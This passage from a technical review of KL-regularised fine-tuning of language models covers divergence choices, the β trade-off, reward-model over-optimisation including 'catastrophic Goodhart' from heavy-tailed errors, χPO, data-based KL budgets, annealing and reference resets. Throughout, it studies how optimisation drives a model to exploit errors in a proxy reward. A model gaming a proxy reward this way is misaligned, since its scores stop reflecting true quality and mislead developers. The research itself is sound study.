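Another group of remedies replaces reverse KL, the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference or target. Reverse KL can stay small when the model omits many of the target's outputs, as long as the model rarely produces anything improbable under the target. Forward KL, the divergence in the opposite direction, becomes large when the model omits the target's outputs.

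Kruszewski and colleagues train directly towards the filtered model, using a family of divergences with a parameter α that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Raising α from 0.25 to 0.995 increased pass@1 from 62.0% to 72.0% but reduced pass@256 from 88.5% to 82.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, α = 0.25 solved only three more of the 200 problems than GRPO with β = 0.1. So α controls much the same trade-off between reliability and coverage as β, with slightly better results in this test. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes mode collapse to reverse KL, and approximates forward KL using groups of sampled answers.

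In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sort problems before training by how often the reference model solves them. For problems it nearly always solves, they store one of its correct answers and use a forward-KL penalty to keep that answer probable. They use no penalty on harder problems. In mathematics and database queries, this gave higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO.

Li and colleagues name reverse KL as a primary cause of the collapse in diversity, but they also found that models trained with reverse KL or with no KL term could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. Reverse KL can't be the whole explanation, since the loss also occurs without a penalty. A weak penalty may simply fail to prevent it.

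Changing the penalty also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty leads to

β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. However, the preference for higher rewards is much milder. If two outputs are equally probable under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1, the worse one keeps 0.5% of their combined probability at β = 0.001, instead of about 10⁻⁴³.

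This target also reduces bad outputs only mildly. For small β, their share is about β·A₀, so cutting harmful replies from 1% to 0.01% would require β ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.22 under the usual penalty.

### Sharing a fixed reward

In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a related question, whether higher entropy keeps training from stalling. They added an entropy bonus in two different ways for the first 500 steps, then removed it. Entropy rose while the bonus was in place, but final accuracy was no better.

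They also trained a model at three ratios of reward gap to β: 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Higher ratios made accuracy level off earlier, but the lowest ratio gave the worst final accuracy. Even a ratio of 200 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰⁰, so the three targets are practically identical, and the differences in accuracy must have come from how training proceeded.

Their method gives each prompt a fixed total reward, which its correct answers share equally. If one of 16 attempts is correct, it gets the whole reward. If eight are correct, each gets an eighth. In large groups, this is equivalent to maximising the logarithm of the success rate, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. The largest improvements on sets of competition problems were 12.5 percentage points on AMC23 and 10 points on AIME24 and AIME25. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so 10 points is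 three problems.

Reward budgeting puts less weight on perfecting what the model can already do, but it doesn't fix the loss of variety. Correct answers to the same prompt all get the same share of the reward, so a rare one still has no advantage over a common one. Entropy often fell further with reward budgeting than without it.

### What changing β can and cannot repair

A developer can check whether a lack of variety comes from the target or from training by comparing the trained model's odds between equally rewarded outputs with the reference model's. If the odds are very different, training has missed the target. A higher β may then help because it pulls the model more strongly towards the reference, though it also allows more failures. If the odds match and the developer still wants more variety, no value of β will provide it, and the reward or the reference has to change.

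When rewards differ, β has to be low enough to suppress bad outputs and high enough to keep several good ones. Cutting rare failures by a factor of F requires β to be at most the reward gap between acceptable and unacceptable outputs divided by log F. Keeping the odds between two good outputs within R:1, when the reference makes them equally likely, requires β to be at least their reward gap divided by log R.

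Suppose a failure lowers the reward by 1, F is 100 and R is 3. If the good outputs' rewards differ by 0.1, any β between 0.09 and 0.22 meets both conditions. If they differ by 0.3, no value works, because variety requires a β of at least 0.27 and safety requires one of at most 0.22. The developer could then increase the penalty for failure or, as MARA does, ignore reward differences among outputs whose rewards are above a threshold.

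A low β also can't ensure that the model learns an answer that the reference almost never gives. Suppose the only correct answer has a reference probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.04 the target gives it a probability of 99%, but a model that learns from its own samples would need about a billion attempts to produce it once.

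## When does a lower temperature make a model worse by the true measure?

Lowering β never reduces the target's mean proxy reward, the score that training uses, but it can reduce the true reward, the quality that the score is meant to measure. The three replies from the first section had reference probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C, and scores of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose C's score is wrong and C is worthless, perhaps because it cites an invented source. Then only B has any value, so the true mean reward is the probability of B.

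| β | KL from the reference (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large (the reference) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 0.76 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.38 | 1.7 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.00 | below 0.001 |

At first, lowering β moves probability from A to both B and C, and the model improves. Below β ≈ 0.76, probability moves from both A and B to C, so the true reward falls. Below β ≈ 0.38, the trained model is worse than the reference, although its score is nearly five times as high.

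The turning point follows from the formula for how fast the reward responds. Raising λ = 1/β changes the log-probability of each output at the rate r(y) − E[r], so the mean of any other quantity v changes at the rate

dE[v]/dλ = E[v·(r − E[r])] = Cov(v, r),

the covariance of v and the proxy reward under the current target. A lower temperature therefore helps as long as higher scores go with higher quality among the outputs that the target produces now. A developer who checks this only on samples from the reference learns the direction of the first step and little about the later ones. In the example the covariance changes sign once, and a later section covers a theorem about when there is only one turning point.

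### Errors that do no harm

Lowering the temperature β can keep raising true quality even when the reward has large errors. Suppose the score is the sum of the true quality v and an error x, which are independent under the reference and normally distributed with standard deviations σ_v and σ_x. The target multiplies each output's probability by exp((v + x)/β), which factors into exp(v/β) and exp(x/β), so quality and error stay independent and their means rise by σ_v²/β and σ_x²/β. Mean true quality therefore keeps rising as β falls, although only half of the gain in score is real if the standard deviations are equal, and only a tenth if σ_x is three times σ_v.

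This result doesn't require normality. If quality and error are independent, the covariance of v and the score equals the variance of v, which is never negative, at every β for which the target exists. Lowering β can therefore do harm only if the errors are related to quality, as they are when the one overrated reply is also worthless.

### The measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of the decline. Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of replies and marked the reply with the higher true reward in each pair as preferred. They then used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

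They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In both cases the true reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

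best-of-n: d·(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − c·log d)

The constants a and c differ between the two methods and between proxies. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

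With larger proxies, the true score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve them. With a larger language model of 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same divergence as with the smaller one.

Individual questions vary a good deal around these averages. For the question of what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 replies by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a true reward of 0.55.

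Gao and colleagues argue that independent normal errors can't explain the decline, for the reason given above. They attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it is useful.

### What the KL penalty did

In most of these runs β was zero, so the curves show a model at successive points in training, not the targets for different values of β. Gao and colleagues also trained with several positive values and found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward. Its effect on the true reward was like that of stopping training early.

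This is not very surprising, because the target p_β has the highest proxy reward of all distributions at a given divergence, and its definition does not favour outputs whose scores are accurate. A penalty can still keep a model from going past the peak in the true measure, but so can stopping training in time. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on their training settings.

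They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the peak and to pass it. Some changes to a model, such as a change in phrasing, add divergence without affecting either reward. A KL budget that suits one method may therefore be wrong for another.

Fresh labels could help more than a different penalty. If developers retrain the proxy k times at equal steps of d, the fitted formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of c·d·log k. This assumes the constants stay the same between rounds, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. Their setup also leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want, so it probably understates the problem.

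### The same peak in direct preference optimization

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. They tried seven values of the coefficient b for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As b fell and the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a small b often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

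The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost at once. It also relied more on length than the larger models did, a simple feature that often distinguishes the preferred summary. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

One of the related methods, IPO, was less prone to over-optimisation. Its loss is (b·Δ − 1)², where Δ is the same margin as in DPO. Unlike the DPO loss, this is lowest at a finite margin, Δ = 1/b, even when a pair has only one label. The other method, SLiC, performed much like DPO. Its loss, max(0, 1 − b·Δ), also stops falling at Δ = 1/b, but it doesn't penalise larger margins.

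Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the DPO-type results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so the results don't favour either formula. Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Developers therefore have to judge the outputs directly to find the peak.

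Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to outputs that never appear in the data. Suppose there are three possible replies and two labels, one preferring the first reply to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the model keeps the reference model's odds between the first two replies, even if it produces the third almost every time. The penalty in the KL-regularised objective, however, covers every output the model produces. In a small test with a single preference pair and values of b from 0.01 to 0.5, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

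### When extreme scores are cheap

Even the full KL penalty may give little protection if a few outputs have enormous errors. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference's scores are heavy-tailed, some distribution has a mean score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as we like.

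The proof raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Since each of these outputs scores more than t, this adds at least about c to the mean score. The KL divergence from the reference distribution is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P), where P is the reference probability of a score above t. With heavy tails, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

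Suppose an output scores above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% increases the mean score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, adding 10 to the mean in this way would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

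Nearly all of the model's outputs are unchanged, so if the extreme scores are errors, its score rises enormously while its average quality stays about the same as the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because the model may be no worse than the reference unless the few extreme outputs are themselves harmful.

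With heavy-tailed scores, the target distribution doesn't exist, because its normalising constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is infinite at every β. The objective then has no maximum. With exponential tails, Z is finite only above a certain β. Kwa and colleagues prove that with independent, light-tailed errors and unbounded quality, the true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Strictly, this requires Z to be finite at every β, which holds for normal errors but not exponential ones.

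A language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible outputs, so Z is always finite in practice. Lowering β can still suddenly shift most of the probability to a faulty output. Suppose one output in a billion has a score of 1,000 by mistake and all the others score about 0. The faulty output gets 1.7% of the target's probability at β = 60 and 98.6% at β = 40. A KL budget is safer here than a fixed β, since a budget of 1 nat limits the faulty output to about 6%. The risk is also lower for a model learning from its own samples, because it would seldom come across such an output.

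### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three cases. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier, but random tokens are a much less realistic reference than a chat model.

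Random samples provide little information about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one they found for Starling scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model's texts. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, while raising the mean reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured rewards rather than errors, so heavy-tailed errors remain possible.

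If errors are light-tailed, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is dependence between error and quality, which can exist even when errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, outputs of middling quality have noisy scores and all others have exact scores, so the highest scores go mostly to middling outputs.

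Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but it can introduce errors. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, for instance, so a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

### A penalty that charges more for rare outputs

Another remedy is to change the penalty. In the example with a cost of 0.15 nats, outputs with a total probability of one in a billion became ten million times as probable. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence depends on the ratio itself. With z(y) = q(y)/π_ref(y), it is (C − 1)/2, where

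C = E_q[z(y)].

C is 1 for the reference, and about 100,000 in that example.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show why C is the natural quantity to penalise. Let e(y) be the error in the reward of output y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_q[|e|] = E_ref[z·|e|] ≤ √(C·E_ref[e²]).

Training a reward model keeps its average squared error under the reference small, and C limits how much worse the error can become for the trained model. The inequality also holds for heavy-tailed errors, as long as their average square is finite.

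Their method, χPO, uses the sum of the χ² and KL divergences as the penalty. At the optimum,

r(y) = β·(z(y) + log z(y)) + constant,

where the usual target has only log z. To train on comparisons, they make the same replacement in the DPO loss and limit the size of the resulting reward gaps. If rewards range from 0 to R, no output can become more than 1 + R/β times as probable as in the reference. Some output must have z ≤ 1, where z + log z is at most 1, and no other output can exceed that value by more than R/β. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are 11 and about 22,000.

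In the example of three replies with a faulty score for C, the combined penalty raises the peak true reward from 0.40 to about 0.60, reached near β = 0.17. The true reward falls below the reference's 0.25 only when β is less than about 0.06. The penalty helps here because C is rare in the reference. It would penalize C even if C's high score were correct, so if C really had been the best reply, the penalty would have slowed the improvement.

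Huang and colleagues describe a case with 1,000 comparisons. Half of the time, the reference gives a decent answer, worth 0.5. It also gives two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each once in 2,000 replies. The comparisons may well include neither rare answer, in which case the reward model can confuse the two. At β = 0.05, the KL target then gives the worthless answer 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% with χPO's penalty. A developer could avoid this by choosing β near 0.15, where the KL target's average quality is within about 0.03 of always giving the decent answer. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no β works well for DPO.

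Another experiment compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia 1B trained with three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

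At their best settings the two methods are practically equal, but setting β too low or training too long does much less damage with χPO. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a term to the KL penalty and weights both terms by the same β. The experiment is also small, with one model and one dataset.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes limiting the Rényi divergence, a family that includes log C. Under this constraint, probabilities grow as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. The paper proves that for a broad class of reward tails, including some heavy ones, a fixed budget for this divergence limits how far the reward can rise.

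### How much divergence can the data support?

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

√min(log M, K).

The budget should therefore grow like log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one increases divergence without improving quality.

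The theory uses a simplified setting. There is a large pool of possible replies whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The comparisons cover M pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the reference also chooses replies without knowing their rewards. In this setting, no method can gain more than

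σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part of the limit that depends on K follows from the first section's result that no distribution can score more than β·log Z on the KL-regularised objective. For normal rewards, β·log Z exceeds the mean by σ²/(2β), so the gain is at most β·K + σ²/(2β). This limit holds for every β and is tightest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ·√(2K).

The part that depends on M comes from counting replies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the other replies from an average one, so even a perfect method can do no better than choose the best of those compared. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ·√(2·log N) above the mean.

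A simple procedure comes close to the limit. It takes about √(2M) replies and compares every pair, which uses the M comparisons and ranks them all. For each prompt, it then draws about e^K relevant replies at random and returns the highest-ranked one. Choosing one reply out of e^K uses at most K nats. For large budgets, the gain approaches σ·√(2·min(K, log(p·√(2M)))), which is within a factor of about √2 of the limit because log √M is half of log M. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model lead to the same rule, because each reply appears in many comparisons and the errors average out.

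The theory explains why gains level off, but not why quality falls. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so the true reward equals the proxy score on average and extra optimisation never does harm. Real reward models lack this property, and the formula doesn't show how fast quality declines once the budget is too large.

### Testing the rule with a 70-billion-parameter judge

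To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the true rewards. They sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a small Qwen3 model, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each, they optimised against every proxy and recorded the highest true reward reached during optimisation. They did this both with best-of-n and by reweighting the samples according to the formula for p_β.

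The peak reward followed √log M closely. For the smallest proxy and best-of-n, the √log M fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all proxy sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods, the √log M fit explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The rule held fairly well even when noise changed a third of the labels and when the true rewards were visibly skewed rather than normal.

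The evidence for the square root is weaker. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √log M with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M was significantly better. Each fit uses only ten models, and the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. Either way, returns to more data diminish very quickly. In the theoretical formula with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

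The experiments also test the peak reward more directly than the best budget. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to about 8 nats, while log 300,000 is 12.6, so with the most data the search may have stopped short of the budget the rule would allow if p were 1. The experiments used no human labels and trained no language model on the proxies. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n, so the rule may need a different constant for reinforcement learning.

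The analysis of χPO also supports a similar rule. Huang and colleagues bound the model's shortfall relative to any well-covered alternative by the sum of two terms, one proportional to β that accounts for excessive caution and one proportional to 1/(β·M) that accounts for over-optimisation. Balancing the two gives a β proportional to 1/√M. No output can then be more than 1 + R/β times as probable as in the reference, so the KL divergence is at most log(1 + R/β), which grows like half of log M.

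With the ordinary KL penalty and a normally distributed proxy reward, β changes only a little with M under the log M rule. The target's divergence is σ²/(2β²), where σ here is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference. A budget of log 600 ≈ 6.4 nats corresponds to β ≈ 0.28σ, and a budget of log 300,000 ≈ 12.6 nats to β ≈ 0.20σ.

Neither analysis gives the budget itself, because nobody knows p or the constants for a real model, but a developer can measure the best budget once and use the rule to adjust it. If the true reward peaks at 5 nats with 10,000 comparisons, 100,000 comparisons should support about 2.3 nats more (log 10).

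## Should the temperature be lowered in stages?

A developer who has chosen a value of β can use it from the first training step, or start at a higher temperature and lower it on a schedule. The second approach, called annealing, is well motivated in theory and clearly helps in one kind of image generation. In language-model training, its gains over a well-chosen constant temperature have been small or hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

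### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing takes its name from metallurgy, where slow cooling lets atoms settle into an orderly arrangement and fast cooling freezes in defects. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi applied the idea to problems such as laying out computer chips. The method makes small random changes to a candidate solution. It accepts every change that raises the reward, and accepts a change that lowers the reward by d with probability exp(−d/β). If the temperature β stays fixed, the search eventually visits each solution in proportion to its probability under the target distribution with a uniform reference.

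Suppose a search can move between three solutions in a row, with rewards of 1, 0 and 2. To get from the first to the third, it has to pass through the second. The table shows the average number of attempts it takes to leave the first and to leave the third.

| β | Attempts to leave the solution worth 1 | Attempts to leave the solution worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

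A search that begins in the poorer solution at β = 0.05 will, in practice, stay there. At β = 0.2 it escapes fairly quickly and spends about 150 times as long in the better solution as in the poorer one. Starting at β = 0.2 and then lowering it therefore makes the search likely to finish in the better solution.

Stuart and Donald Geman proved in 1984 that such a search finds the best solution, with a probability approaching one, if the temperature at step k never drops below c/log k for a large enough constant c. In 1988 Bruce Hajek showed that the smallest c that works is d, the depth of the deepest local optimum. The depth of a local optimum is the reward that the search must give up before it can reach something better. More generally, a temperature β_k that falls steadily to zero works exactly when the sum of exp(−d/β_k) over all steps is infinite. Each term is roughly the chance of escaping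 the deepest local optimum at that step. If these chances add up to a finite number, the search may stay stuck there forever. With β_k = d/log k, each chance is 1/k, and the sum grows without limit.

This guarantee requires very slow cooling. Reaching β = d/20 takes e²⁰ steps, or about 490 million, and reaching d/30 takes about ten trillion. Practical schedules therefore cool much faster, often by multiplying the temperature by a constant such as 0.9 at regular intervals. The sum is then finite and the guarantee no longer holds, but the search often finds a good solution in a reasonable time.

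The theorem doesn't carry over directly to training a generative model. The KL-regularised objective is concave in the distribution q, so a model that could represent every distribution would have no poor local optima. The obstacles in training come from the network's limits and from learning on a finite number of samples. Annealing may still help with those. Dymetman's warm start from a moderate temperature, for example, helped against mode collapse.

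### Same destination or a new one

Suppose a schedule lowers β from 0.5 to 0.1 and then holds it there. The optimum is the same as for a constant β of 0.1, so with enough training the schedule affects only the intermediate models. If training stops early, the schedule also affects the final model.

A schedule that ends at a β of 0.1 may beat a constant β of 0.5 only because 0.1 is a better value. A fair test also needs runs with β held constant at 0.1 and at a few values in between, all with the same amount of training.

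The size of the steps matters too. LINFA's *Adaptive Annealing*, a page of documentation for a statistics library, describes a rule that moves the distribution by about the same KL divergence each time. For the target p_β, raising the inverse temperature λ = 1/β by a small amount ε moves the target by about ε²·Var(r)/2 nats. A step of δ nats therefore requires

ε = √(2δ/Var(r)).

For the three replies from the first section and steps of 0.1 nats, the rule lowers β from a very large value to 1.3, then to 0.72, 0.51, 0.38, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.16. The next step can go to 0.1, because by then almost all the probability is on the best reply. Eight equal steps in λ would be worse, since the first would move the target by about 0.4 nats and the last by almost nothing.

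### The hidden schedule in repeated training

Developers often train a model in several rounds and use the result of each round as the reference for the next. This lowers the temperature even if β never changes. Let π₀ be the original reference. If the first round reaches its target, the new reference is

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The second round multiplies this by exp(r(y)/β) again, which gives π₀(y)·exp(2r(y)/β). After T rounds the target is

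π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(T·r(y)/β),

the same as for a single round at temperature β/T. If the rounds use different temperatures, their inverse temperatures add up. For the three replies with β = 1 in every round, the results are as follows.

| Round | Equivalent β | Probability of the best reply | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
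| 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 3.0 |

A developer who monitored only the divergence from the current reference would see small, shrinking values even as the model moved almost as far from the original as it could. With an imperfect reward, repeated rounds can therefore cause over-optimisation at a β that was safe for one round. Developers can detect this drift by keeping a copy of the original model and measuring the divergence from it.

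The equivalence requires every round to reach its target, which may not happen in real training. Suppose the original model gives two equally good answers equally often, but the first round happens to end with odds of 99:1 between them. If the reference stays the same, the next round's target is still 1:1, so the penalty pushes the odds back toward equal. If the reference is reset to the model from the first round, the target becomes 99:1 and the penalty preserves the imbalance. One long run at β/T avoids this problem because its reference never changes.

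### Resetting the reference in DPO

The same arithmetic applies to DPO. In the earlier example with an 88% majority and b = 0.5, the best margin was 4 nats. Five rounds with resets give a total margin of 20 nats, the same as the best margin for b = 0.1 without resets.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of updating the reference model during training. A hard update replaces it with the current model every few hundred steps, or more often. A soft update moves its parameters a fraction of the way towards the current model's at every step.

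They first tested this on Pythia models of three sizes, using dialogues and Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of ordinary DPO, using 500 prompts per comparison. The table shows the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points, for a soft update of 0.6 and a hard update every 512 steps.

| Parameters | Soft, dialogue | Soft, summaries | Hard, dialogue | Hard, summaries |
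|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | +10.0 | +4.6 | +3.0 | +5.4 |
| 6.9 billion | −5.6 | −7.8 | +2.2 | +8.4 |
| 12 billion | +4.0 | −1.2 | +5.2 | −3.6 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Results were better for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. When training started from the base model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% with ordinary DPO and 27.7% with hard updates. When it started from the instruction-tuned model, the rates were 40.3% and 42.8%. The figures for ordinary DPO came from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

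If resets only lowered the temperature, a smaller b with a fixed reference should work as well. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this by training the smallest Pythia model at several values of b, with and without updates to the reference. They compared GPT-4's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness at different KL divergences from the original model. At small divergences, the methods scored about the same. At larger ones, quality fell with a fixed reference, while the models with updates kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak. The ratings covered only 150 deliberately provocative prompts, but this is the most direct evidence that resets do something that a smaller constant b does not.

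The reason is less certain. The DPO loss flattens as margins grow, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard for a model to recover once its probabilities for the training replies have started to fall. Resetting the reference returns every margin to zero and restores the slope. Rafailov and colleagues had used a small test to show that DPO moves probability to sequences outside the data. In the same test, updating the reference reduced the probability of those sequences. But a smaller b also keeps the loss from flattening, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, so this explanation seems incomplete.

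### Resets in long reinforcement learning runs

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how researchers at NVIDIA used resets to keep a reasoning model improving over a very long run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions, using GRPO with a β of 0.0001. When scores on held-out problems fell or stopped rising, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser. They say progress stalled because the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss, so updates shrank.

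Any benefit here must come from how training proceeds, because the hidden fall from β to β/T barely changes the target. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a β of 0.0001 already multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10,000. After eight rounds the factor is e^80,000, but in both cases the target puts practically no probability on wrong answers.

One possible cause is the way the program estimates the penalty. Let u be a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the model. The penalty for that token is β·(u − log u − 1). If the model produces a token that is 10,000 times as probable under the reference as under the model, the penalty is about 1, as large as a typical reward signal. Such tokens are rare, but a batch of millions may contain some. A reset makes u equal to 1 for every token, so the penalty is zero until the model changes again.

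The clearest evidence for resets in *Scaling Up RL* comes from its second run. The first run had become unstable and its scores had dropped, but they started rising again after a reset with everything else unchanged. Even this doesn't show whether the new reference or the restarted optimiser was responsible. Around later resets, the researchers also added training data, penalised answers that never ended, doubled the number of attempts per question and allowed longer answers. The final model beat its starting point by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but those gains reflect the whole training recipe.

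### Weakening the pull of a teacher

*KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a falling KL coefficient, β, with constant ones. Unusually, its reference is a stronger teacher, so a higher β means more imitation. A high β at the start therefore gives the model something to learn from before it can earn many rewards by itself. In ordinary reward training, the model starts at the reference, so a high β at the start only slows it down.

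The student had 1.5 billion parameters and the teacher 7 billion. The researchers tried constant coefficients of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, and a schedule that fell from 0.005 to 0.001 by 0.00005 per step. With a constant 0.005, answers quickly became too long, and many hit the length limit before finishing. With a constant 0.001, training was stable but made less use of the teacher.

| Training method | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
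|---|---|
| Before this stage | 51.4 |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 54.6 |
| Imitation only | 56.1 |
| Reward and imitation, constant 0.002 | 56.8 |
| Reward and imitation, falling from 0.005 to 0.001 | 57.2 |

The schedule improved on the best constant temperature by 0.4 points. It did better on five of the six benchmarks and worse on the other. On one of the five, a set of 500 problems, it solved two more problems, a difference that could easily be noise.

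A finer search over constants might also find one that matches the schedule. The schedule reached 0.001 after 80 of the 280 steps, so its average over the run was about 0.0016, between two of the constants that Xu and colleagues tried. In a second experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter student, the annealed version averaged 32.5, compared with 31.3 for reward alone and 30.8 for imitation alone. This result supports combining the two signals but doesn't show whether the coefficient should fall.

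All these coefficients give nearly the same target distribution, because even a coefficient of 0.005 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least e²⁰⁰. The target is close to the teacher's distribution with the wrong answers removed. The schedule therefore mainly changes how training approaches that target.

### Scheduling the sampling temperature

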